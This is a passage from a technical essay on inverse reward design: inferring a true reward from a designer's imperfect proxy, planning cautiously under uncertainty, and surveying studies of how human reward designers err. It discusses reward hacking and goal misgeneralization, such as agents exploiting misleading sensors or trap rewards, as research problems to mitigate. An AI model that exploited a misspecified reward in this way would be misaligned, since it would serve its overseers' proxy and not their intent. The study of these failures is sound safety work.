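With more than one environment, a change in the weights cancels only if it is orthogonal to the differences in every environment. Suppose the designer adds a second garden, with a choice between four squares of dirt and one of grass, and writes a proxy for it that sends the robot over the grass. The first garden could not separate weights −1 and −3 from weights 0 and −1. With the second, if the available proxies are evenly divided between the two routes, the odds in favour of −1 and −3 become about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1.

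Covering a direction does not guarantee a precise answer, however. One garden might be all dirt and another all grass, each with a short route and a long one. Together they cover both weights, but a reliable designer's proxies would send the robot along the shorter route in each, which shows only that she dislikes both terrains. To learn how many squares of dirt she would accept to avoid one of grass, the robot needs environments whose routes trade dirt against grass at different rates.

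The researchers tested the approach with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds, both for each grid separately and for all five together. No grid contained all the terrain types. The second study had 60 participants and a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing them jointly and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

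Part of that advantage might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing the task, since the usual method passes the designer's proxy straight to the robot. The researchers therefore also applied inverse reward design to the jointly written proxies. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but separate design still did significantly better there, and it also did better in the arm study.

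Further experiments on the grid worlds varied the environments. In one, the researchers counted how many reward functions would produce the desired path in each grid. When that number was large, people finished faster because many slider settings worked, but the resulting rewards had higher regret in new environments. Separate design helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two terrains per grid, or with all five, it did about as well as joint design. It clearly saved time with five environments, but the saving was not clear with three, seven or nine.

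All of these participants saw the desired path on the screen and had to find weights that reproduced it. That let the researchers measure regret against a known true reward, but it also removed much of what makes real reward design hard, because designers normally have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like. The studies therefore support the claim that people find it easier to match behaviour one environment at a time, but they provide less evidence about how well people can express their own goals as weights.

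### Comparing inferior behaviours

A designer's final proxy mostly reveals which behaviour she thinks is best, and says little about how she would rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with a program that buys airline tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. In the training environment, a $7 nonstop flight is the best choice. Alice adjusts her proxy until the program picks it, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. In deployment, the program buys a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want.

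The proposed solution replaces the single design task with a series of small questions, called queries. In each query, Alice sees a few reward functions and picks the best. For instance, the program can offer two rewards that ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is as good as the $7 one. Alice prefers the reward that leads to the $8 flight, and the program learns that the overnight penalty outweighs the $2 difference in price.

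The inference is the same as before, except that the normaliser sums only over the rewards in the query. This takes far less computation, and it also changes what the program can learn from the answer. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of n behaviours can give n different answers. If she compares them two at a time, the program can eventually learn which of the n! possible rankings is hers. With the garden's three routes, that is six possible rankings instead of three possible winners.

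The program chooses each query to maximise expected information gain, the average reduction in its uncertainty about the true reward. It calculates this as its uncertainty about which option Alice will pick, minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. The subtraction discounts answers that are hard to predict only because Alice is nearly indifferent between the options, since those answers provide little information about her reward. Searching every possible query would take too long, so the program builds one by repeatedly adding the reward function that raises the expected gain most.

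In another version, Alice sets one or a few weights herself and the program fixes the rest. The program can choose those fixed weights to produce behaviour that no sensible proxy would. In the garden, it could fix the weight on flowers at +10. The robot would then take the detour, and Alice's choices could reveal what she thinks of the detour. Such queries can therefore reveal her view of features that were present but had no effect on behaviour.

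The simulations used two settings, a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot and cold objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, although large queries did better on the first question. Choosing queries for their expected information improved the results substantially. The quick method of building queries performed as well as a search through 10,000 random ones.

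Another experiment shows that an agent can be confident and wrong. The true reward depended on combinations of features, while the simulated designer answered questions about simple weighted sums. The method worked well when the inference allowed for combinations, but when it assumed that the true reward was also a simple weighted sum, the agent became confident and had high regret in the test environments. Low posterior uncertainty therefore does not prove good coverage, since the agent may have excluded the true reward before asking any questions.

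In these experiments, a program rather than a person generated the answers. It used the same likelihood and the same β of 0.5 as the inference, so the designer model was correct by construction. Both settings also included every feature in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that the method cannot infer the weight of an absent feature. Asking more questions also cannot distinguish two sensors that always agree, because their readings match for every option in every query. Solving either problem requires a different environment.

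### Searching for environments that expose the proxy

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes the environment for which the designer should write a reward next. The designer starts with a proxy for a few environments. The robot infers a distribution over true rewards, then searches a large collection of possible environments for the one in which a new proxy would give it the most information about the true reward. The designer writes a proxy for that environment, and the cycle repeats. If she realises that the reward needs another feature, the robot recalculates the distribution from all her earlier proxies with the new feature included.

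The search looks only one environment ahead and considers a random sample of candidates each time. Even so, the robot must solve a planning problem for each pair of candidate environment and reward it still considers possible. To reduce computation further, He and Dragan assume when scoring a candidate that the designer would respond with the true reward.

They tested the method on a simplified driving task in which a car moves into the left-hand lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The reward had six features, including distance to other cars, progress and control effort. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret in new environments faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most nearby traffic. Heavy traffic was a poor predictor of where a proxy would fail. One environment that exposed a failure was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where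 the current reward made the car crash.

Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own university, then designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew their true rewards, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and driving off the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules but, for instance, narrowly missed another vehicle. An automatic search for rule violations would have overlooked these environments.

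Larian and colleagues treat the choice of environments as a covering problem. They list every constraint on the reward that feedback could supply in any of the training environments. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, then chooses individual pieces of feedback the same way. In simple grid worlds, the rewards learned this way had zero regret in held-out environments with every type of feedback. In a second domain, which contained lava, the regret was close to zero. Rewards learned from randomly chosen feedback under the same budget had higher regret, and that feedback covered only a small fraction of the constraints.

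The number of environments did not explain the result. With demonstrations in the grid worlds, random choice used 5.2 environments on average and the algorithm used 4.3. In the lava domain, randomly chosen comparisons were less informative than randomly chosen emergency stops. This is because two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, even when lava is present, whereas people stop a robot when it is about to enter lava.

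The algorithm of Larian and colleagues relies on a teacher who knows the true reward and makes no mistakes. It therefore shows how much a good selection of environments could achieve, and a designer who is still working out what she wants would probably achieve less. Full coverage also means covering only the constraints that the training environments can supply, and the held-out environments came from the same generator.

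All these methods can search only among environments that somebody can already describe or simulate. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development collection includes every situation that will arise in deployment, and they offer no formal guarantee that it will find the failures. The same assumption appears in research on agents that learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that once somebody has identified situations where the intended and mistaken goals lead to different behaviour, developers can train in them. It notes that other assumptions may be necessary if no such situation is available before deployment. It also assumes that the reward is correct in those situations, but acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. Inverse reward design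 similarly requires the designer to recognise good behaviour in the strange environment.

### What the choice of environments reveals

So far the robot has learned only from the proxy and has taken the training environment as given. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that this leaves out potentially large pieces of information. Designers tend to choose development environments that communicate what they think is important about the objective. For example, a company that fills its test warehouse with fragile vases probably cares about vases, whatever weights its engineers write into the proxy reward.

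To use this information, the robot would need a model of how the designer chooses environments. The posterior would then gain another factor, P(M | w), the probability that a designer with true weights w would test in environment M. That factor can depend on weights that cancel everywhere else in the calculation, so the robot could learn something about lava even from a garden that has none.

A robot could draw a dangerous conclusion from the absence of lava in its training environments. Suppose a designer who has thought about lava includes it 60% of the time if its true reward is −4 and 20% of the time if it is −1. A robot that assumes she has thought about it, starts with equal belief in both values and sees no lava would lower its belief in −4 to a third, and so conclude that lava is probably fairly harmless. But if only one designer in ten thinks of lava at all, its absence is almost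 no evidence, and the belief should fall only to 49%. The correct inference depends on how likely the designer was to have thought of lava, and inverse reward design is meant to handle oversights in which she did not.

Hadfield-Menell doubted that it made sense to study this kind of strategic behaviour within the original model. A designer who realises that her tests leave out part of the deployment environment can add it and write a proxy that handles it. When a robot proposes the environments, as in He and Dragan's method, the choice of environments no longer conveys information from the designer, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring it. But the designer's initial environments and the collection from which the robot draws its proposals still reflect what people thought to include.

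## Acting on an uncertain reward

The garden robot has a probability for each candidate reward and must now choose a route. Suppose the deployment garden offers route A, which again crosses four squares of dirt, and a new route C, which crosses one square of dirt and one of lava. Both end on the target, so we can leave its value out of the sums for now. The robot assigns probability 1 to dirt being worth −1, and probability 1/2 each to lava being worth −1 or −4. It could plan in at least three ways.

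| Planning rule | Lava weight used | Value of A | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy literally | −1 | −4 | −2 | C |
| Maximise expected return | −2.5 | −4 | −3.5 | C |
| Plan for the worst case | −4 | −4 | −5 | A |

Maximising expected return leads to the same route as the literal proxy, although the returns differ. Returns are linear in the weights, so a route's expected return is its return under the average weights, and the robot is again planning with one fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this ignores the uncertainty they computed. The average weight for lava comes entirely from the prior, so a robot that started out more than two-thirds confident that this weight was −4 would have taken the dirt route.

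The worst-case planner scores each route by its lowest return under any candidate reward function. It chooses a route whose expected return is half a point lower in order to avoid a possible loss of one point.

### Two ways to take the worst case

In practice, the robot works with a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two rules for planning with such a sample. One takes the worst case over the whole trajectory:

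choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The other takes it separately at each step, where φ(sₜ) stands for the features of the state at time t:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Suppose the sample contains only two candidates, one with grass −3 and lava −1, the other with grass −1 and lava −4. A route over one square of grass and one of lava is worth −4 under the first and −5 under the second, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is −5. Taking the worst case at each step instead gives −3 for the grass and −4 for the lava, or −7. If the alternative is six squares of dirt, worth −6, an agent using the trajectory rule crosses the lava, while one using the step rule takes the dirt.

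Here the step rule gets the right answer. The candidate with grass −3 and lava −4 has a posterior probability of 0.44, but the sample happened to miss it. In a preliminary comparison of planning methods, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step rule substantially more robust, and they suggest that sampling gaps like this one are the reason. The trajectory rule needs a single sample that gives every terrain a low reward, while the step rule can use a low reward for grass from one sample and a low reward for lava from another.

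The step rule can also combine worst cases that cannot both be true. Suppose the robot with two sensors knows that a target is worth 10 but not which sensor's reading determines the reward. A route passes one cell that only the first sensor registers as a target and another that only the second does. The route is worth 10 under either candidate reward, but the step rule assigns it 0 because it uses the lower candidate reward at each cell.

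### Why caution needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely, and that he took a long time to find out why. It failed because the inference could not determine part of the reward, just as it cannot determine the target's weight in the garden.

Suppose the sample contains one candidate with lava −1 and target 0, and another with lava −4 and target 10. Route A is then worth −4 or 6, and route C is worth −2 or 5. The worst cases are −4 for A and −2 for C, so the worst-case planner crosses the lava. Both routes reach the target, so its value shouldn't affect the choice, but it makes the candidate with harmless lava the worst case for both. A complete set of candidates would include lava −4 with target 0, and the planner would take the dirt route again. But a sampling program won't find every value of a quantity that the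 evidence doesn't constrain. An expected-return planner avoids this problem because the target adds the same amount to the average value of both routes.

Moving a feature's zero point doesn't affect the inference, but it can change which action worst-case planning picks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. If someone shifts the features so that the second action's are all zero, every candidate reward function assigns that action a reward of 0. The planner then picks the second action unless every candidate assigns the first a higher reward. Shifting the features so that the first action's are all zero would favour the first action instead.

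Their remedy is to subtract from each candidate's valuation a constant cᵢ, the value that the same candidate gives to some reference point:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ (wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

They tried three reference points. In the garden, with the target worth either 0 or 10, each leads to different behaviour:

- **The starting state.** All candidates agree that staying at the start is worth 0. The trip along the dirt could be worth −4 if the target is worthless, so a robot that is able to stay put does so.
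- **The feature counts from training.** Route A has the same features as the training behaviour and scores 0 under every candidate. Route C scores 2 if lava is harmless and −1 if it isn't. The robot takes the dirt.
- **The other trajectories.** The constant is the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories, which is a smoothed version of the best available return. With only the two routes available, A scores −2.13 in its worst case and C scores −1.31, so the robot crosses the lava.

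The last result is less reckless than it looks. Taking the dirt falls two points short of the best alternative if lava is harmless, while crossing the lava falls one point short if lava is harmful. A planner that minimizes its largest possible shortfall therefore crosses the lava.

The choice of reference point determines what the robot does when the candidate rewards disagree. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that if a system should behave differently when it is uncertain what to do, someone has to specify that behaviour, because the system cannot work it out itself. In the preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a trajectory like those it had followed in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

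### The Lavaland experiments

The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a family of randomly generated grid worlds with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward told the robot to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared four conditions:

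- **Side effects.** The robot could identify every terrain, including lava, but the training maps contained no lava.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had the two sensors described earlier, which agreed in training but disagreed about lava in the test.
- **Raw observations.** The robot saw the 50 numbers per cell described earlier instead of terrain indicators. The proxy was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, with scores of 1 for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
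- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy then gave each label the same scores.

In the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, the experimenters drew the proxy at random instead of having a person write it. They measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. One robot followed the proxy literally. The others ran inverse reward design, each with one of the two approximations to the normaliser, and planned for the worst case.

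The robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the robot that took the proxy reward literally in both of the simpler conditions. The results with raw observations were much the same, although the designer had forgotten lava and the robot had no feature that identified it. The posterior included weights that happened to penalise lava, so the robot avoided it when planning for the worst case.

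Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for lava, and there was a fair chance that it would classify at least one lava cell as a target, which would attract the literal robot. Inference also became harder, because the classifier is a non-linear function of the raw observations but the inferred reward had to be linear in them. Inference had to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and also estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

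The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The experiments therefore do not show how much caution lengthened the robot's routes or how often it made the robot miss targets. The choice of planner also favoured the method somewhat, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had picked the best planner using the features of the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions before the main experiment.

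### Is the caution justified?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain in case it is lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the more basic objection that a rational agent should maximise expected utility. If the garden robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, crossing is better by half a point on average, and a robot that keeps refusing such bets will do worse in the long run.

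Hadfield-Menell granted that, as far as the robot could tell, the new terrain might be a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the gold. He defended risk aversion as a way to account for a fact the model leaves out, that some failures are catastrophic. The 2017 paper gave the weights a Gaussian prior, which treats extreme values as very unlikely. Hadfield-Menell suggested that a prior with heavier tails would be more realistic, and Filan replied that heavy tails would not help if they were symmetric.

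Filan's point holds in the garden example. Suppose the robot assigns a 5% chance that lava is worth −100 and a 5% chance that it is worth +100, and splits the rest equally between −1 and −4. The average value of lava is −2.25, and a robot that maximises expected return still crosses it. If the robot rules out +100 and spreads that 5% equally over −1 and −4, the average falls to about −7.4 and the robot takes the dirt. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the heavy tail would have to be on the bad side only, and said that it might then be easier to change the planner's objective than to keep adjusting the prior.

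On this view, worst-case planning is a rough substitute for a lopsided prior, and the dispute is about whether what designers overlook is more often disastrous than wonderful. That seems plausible for a robot that already has an acceptable route, since missing a shortcut loses it a few points and lava might destroy it. It is less plausible for a robot that searches for new medicines, because most of the value may come from unfamiliar options. Hadfield-Menell also suggested, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that planners work with simplified models of the world, and that planning conservatively in such a model probably gives better average results in the real world.

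Even a robot that maximises expected return can use the full posterior if it can ask questions. If the designer could tell it which lava weight was right, the robot would take C half the time and A the other half, averaging −3 instead of −3.5. Asking would therefore raise its expected return by half a point, but the robot can calculate this gain only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up queries of this kind to be key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

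A planner can also be partly cautious. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages over the worst fraction of outcomes instead of taking the single worst. In the garden, the robot avoids the lava if that fraction is below three-quarters and crosses it if the fraction is higher. Someone has to choose the fraction, since the posterior doesn't determine it.

### Worst cases beyond small grids

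The 2017 method solves planning problems as part of its inference, which is slow on anything larger than a small grid. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues avoid most of this planning in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers rewards from demonstrations. They learn a distribution over Q-values. An action's Q-value is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, so subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives a distribution over rewards in one step. They tested the method on grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and they describe it as the first Bayesian method of its kind to train from raw pixels.

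Any of the cautious planners above could use such a posterior, but its uncertainty estimates are trained only where there are data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding trajectories from states that the expert did not visit. This helps with unvisited parts of a known environment, but not with terrain that nobody has recorded or simulated.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a set of candidate rewards instead of a posterior. All candidates have the same average and spread, and a given correlation with the proxy, measured over the states and actions that a known reference policy visits. The agent plans for the worst candidate. Fixing the average gives the reference policy the same value under every candidate, so the method has a built-in reference point. The resulting objective rewards a high proxy score and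 penalises departures from the reference policy, which connects it to the guarantees, discussed in a later section, for agents kept near known behaviour. The worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low where the reference policy never goes, so this planner would treat any unvisited terrain as lava.

A set of candidates this large includes many rewards that no designer would want, and planning against them can make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore added a version that considers only weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. They tested both versions in simulations that included traffic control and pandemic policy, but tested only the general version on insulin dosing. Both achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and both stayed competitive on the true reward. The version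 with known features lost some of its advantage when the evaluation used features absent from its training.

The method takes the correlation between proxy and true reward as an input, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They trained agents at several values and kept the one with the highest worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. Because they chose these values based on the agents' performance, the values don't measure how good the proxies were.

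### Discounting and repairing a doubtful proxy

Another approach keeps the proxy but trusts it less where it seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the average value that several independently trained estimators give the action, σₘ is the spread of their estimates, and σₕ is the spread of people's ratings of the action's reward. The constants λ, α and β control how heavily the agent discounts uncertain actions.

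The formula has its own reference-point problem. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = 0.5, and no disagreement among the raters, route C has an average of −3.5 and a spread of 1.5, so it scores −3.5/2.5 = −1.4. Route A has no spread and scores −4. Dividing C's negative average by 2.5 brings it closer to zero, so the discount makes the lava more attractive. If the target's 10 points are included, C scores 2.6 and A scores 6, and the robot takes the dirt. Singha's proofs that the score falls as uncertainty rises assume a positive average.

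In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, Singha's agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 times for a standard learning algorithm. Its mean reward was 1.23, against about 166 for the standard algorithm. Singha calls the low reward intentional, because the agent forgoes the traps' rewards. But an agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned about 8, since reaching the goal gave 10 points and each step subtracted 0.1. Singha's agent probably avoided most of the traps without often reaching the goal.

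The method assumes that the proxy's errors are largest where uncertainty is high. The experiment made this true by design, using simulated raters and making one of them five times noisier at the traps than elsewhere. Real raters might all make the same mistake, in which case uncertainty would be low even though the proxy was wrong. Singha also acknowledges that fixed constants may not suit every stage of training, that the method takes two to three times as much computation to train, and that it may suppress useful exploration.

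*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, instead adds a learned correction to the designer's proxy. The agent trains on the current version of the reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction has to fit these comparisons, but the training procedure pushes it towards zero wherever the original proxy ranked the two behaviours correctly. Where the proxy ranked them wrongly, the procedure tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. In the garden example, if the designer preferred route A to route C, the correction would lower C's reward by more than two points.

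In tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes, the method outperformed the reference policy every time. Within the available number of comparisons, it also matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. Correcting the proxy took fewer comparisons than starting without it, which suggests that even a proxy that leads to very bad behaviour can contain useful information.

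Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random noise, so no people took part. Their bounds on cumulative regret apply to a version with extra exploration that they did not test. For the tested version, they prove that the agent's policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing, but the proof requires comparisons without noise. In the insulin task, performance eventually declined when an agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than agents had trained during the repair.

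According to the paper on reward repair, inverse reward design assumes a proxy that already produces near-optimal behaviour, and the paper's test environments violate this assumption. The two methods also need information at different times. Inverse reward design can lead a robot to avoid lava the first time it encounters any, whereas repair can penalise the lava route only after somebody has seen the robot take it, even if only in simulation.

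## Whether designers behave as the model assumes

Inverse reward design assumes a Boltzmann-rational designer, whose probability of choosing a proxy rises exponentially with how good the resulting behaviour is in training. If real designers make other kinds of mistakes, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions from their proxies. Cautious planning may not correct for this, because it guards only against rewards that still have some probability in the posterior.

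The likelihood formula combines several claims about the designer:

- She knows the true value of any behaviour that a proxy might produce.
- She knows which behaviour each proxy will produce, so she has the right picture of how the agent plans.
- She chooses from a set of proxies that the robot also knows.
- Her mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more costly, and a mistake in one environment doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

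Somebody also has to choose β, and a designer's proxies alone can't settle its value.

### Reliability and the size of the true reward

β and the true weights enter the likelihood only as a product, so the robot can't tell a careful designer with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. More proxies from the same person don't help, because the probability of each one depends on the same product.

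Even the sign of β is ambiguous. A designer with weights −w* and β = −1, who tends to pick the worst proxies for their own weights, would write every proxy with the same probability as a designer with weights w* and β = 1. Assuming that β is positive is roughly the weakest form of the proxy-closeness assumption, and it has to be justified by something other than the proxy.

β also depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the designer values the dirt route two dollars more than the grass route. With β = 1 and equally many proxies for each route, she writes a proxy for the dirt route 88% of the time. If the robot counts in cents, the difference is 200, and β = 1 makes her practically infallible.

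The garden example fixed the scale by setting dirt at −1, but the robot still can't determine both β and the grass weight from one proxy. A designer with β = 1 and grass at −3 has an 88% chance of writing a proxy for the dirt route, and so does a designer with β = 1/2 and grass at −4. To tell these designers apart, the robot would need several proxies for gardens with different trade-offs. For example, if the choice were four squares of dirt or one of grass, the first designer would favour the grass 73% of the time and the second would have no preference.

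In the 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say informally that two rewards which would produce similar behaviour in training "should be treated as equally likely", but their formula doesn't treat them that way. In the two-route garden with four proxies and β = 1, the probability of the designer's proxy is 0.44 if the true weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass. Doubling both weights doesn't change which route is better, but it raises the probability to 0.49. With dirt fixed at −1, the probability is 0.27 for a grass weight of −2.1 and 0.50 for −30, although both designers want the dirt route. The designer with grass at −2.1 barely prefers that route, so she writes a proxy for the wrong one almost half the time.

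The informal claim holds for an infallible designer and, trivially, for one who chooses at random. For designers between those extremes, two candidate rewards are guaranteed to have the same likelihood only if they agree on how much better each behaviour is than the others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a similar gap for agents that infer rewards from behaviour. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor and two kinds of adjustment that don't affect comparisons between policies. Those adjustments leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour unchanged, but rescaling does not.

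### Whether designers can foresee what a proxy will do

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world of Singh and colleagues. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, aiming to keep the agent fed for as many of a run's 200 steps as possible. The reward was only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the rest worked with a four-by-four one.

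Every participant knew the true objective, so the experiment nearly guaranteed the first premise. Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward that was invalid in at least one arrangement of food and water, meaning that the best policy for that reward kept the agent fed for fewer steps than the best possible policy. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

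Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, because the method treats a proxy as reliable only for the environments its designer had in mind. The result supports that idea, but not the exponential formula. If value is the number of fed steps per run and β = 1, the formula makes a designer about 22,000 times less likely to write a given proxy that loses ten fed steps than one that loses none. One participant submitted a reward under which the best policy is to keep drinking indefinitely. A mistake that large fits the formula only if β is very small in those units.

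Designers don't need the second premise if they test a proxy instead of predicting its effects. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. But the behaviour designers see in tests depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors, which determine how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. With one reward function, agents stayed fed for an average of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 training steps at 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. The robot's model of the planner therefore has to match both the learning algorithm the designer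 tested and its settings.

Designers also tune their rewards to a particular learner. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier arrangements, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test, because it required only one discarded reward to do better with one algorithm, by at least four fed steps per run. Some differences were much larger, though. One participant discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per run with one of the algorithms, and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2.

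Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, had more encouraging results with people who were not AI experts. In their main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They had to specify the behaviour they saw both as a table of rewards that would produce it and as a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end. They succeeded in 47% of cases with rewards and 18% with goals. Many had listed facts that were true only partway through. Five further participants watched new videos that showed more clearly when facts changed, and they succeeded in 67% of cases with rewards and 73% with goals.

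Another 15 people saw a reward table and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 91% of the time. On small tasks, then, people without training can often predict what a planner will do with a reward. But Rani and colleagues used deterministic tasks in which the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, so they didn't test whether people would foresee an agent collecting a small reward forever, as the participant whose reward favoured endless drinking had failed to do.

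### Proxies the designer never considered

The robot's calculation includes every proxy that the robot assumes the designer could have written, and it treats the ones she didn't write as rejected. A real designer may never have considered most of them. The experts in the study by Booth and colleagues tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Some reasoned about what had gone wrong before changing a number, while others relied on intuition, rules of thumb they had heard, or random changes.

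The earlier garden has three routes: four squares of dirt, two of grass, or a detour over six of dirt and one of flowers. Suppose there is one proxy for each route. The robot knows that dirt is worth −1 and grass −4, and thinks flowers are equally likely to be worth −1 or +5. The designer dislikes flowers, so their true value is −1. She has thought of only the proxies for the grass route and the detour. Those routes are worth −8 and −7 to her, respectively, so she writes the proxy for the detour.

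If the robot knows which two proxies she compared, and β = 1, its belief that flowers are worth +5 rises from 50% to 58%. If it assumes that she also considered the dirt route, its belief rises to 95% instead. The detour crosses two more squares of dirt and one more of flowers than the dirt route, so liking flowers seems to be the only good reason to prefer the detour.

This is an example of choice-set misspecification, in which the robot is wrong about the options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study in which Freedman and colleagues found that the effects could be catastrophic. The study simulated people choosing paths through grids with lava, while the robot assumed a different set of available paths. The results were worst when the best path a person had considered was the worst one in the robot's assumed set, because the robot could then conclude that lava was desirable. The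 short queries of *Active Inverse Reward Design* largely avoid this problem because the robot knows exactly which proxies the designer compared.

### Mistakes that point the same way

Published rewards suggest that designers share some habits. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, looking for reward shaping, in which a designer rewards behaviour she expects to help, as well as the outcomes she wants. They were confident that 13 used it and thought that two more arguably did. Examples included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles and steering straight, and a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

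Some ways of adding such hints leave the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately, so that designers can check one against the other. Driving also casts doubt on the first premise, because the true reward depends on the interests of passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, among others. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward serves them all. An engineer who adjusts the weights may not know the true value of the behaviour she sees.

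Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse designers and learning methods that reward a state for what it leads to. They distinguish the reward of a state, which is what makes it good in itself, from its value, which includes everything the agent can expect to gain from there. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from scale and an added constant, it has the form

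r̃ = (1 − κ) r* + κ V*

Here V* is the value under the best policy, and κ is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 up to 1. (Marklund and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the designer's reliability.)

Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and an attempt to move to the instrumental goal succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the agent gets a reward of −1 and can either stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The designer wants the agent to keep cycling through the states, and the worst the agent can do is stay at the instrumental goal, getting −1 at every step.

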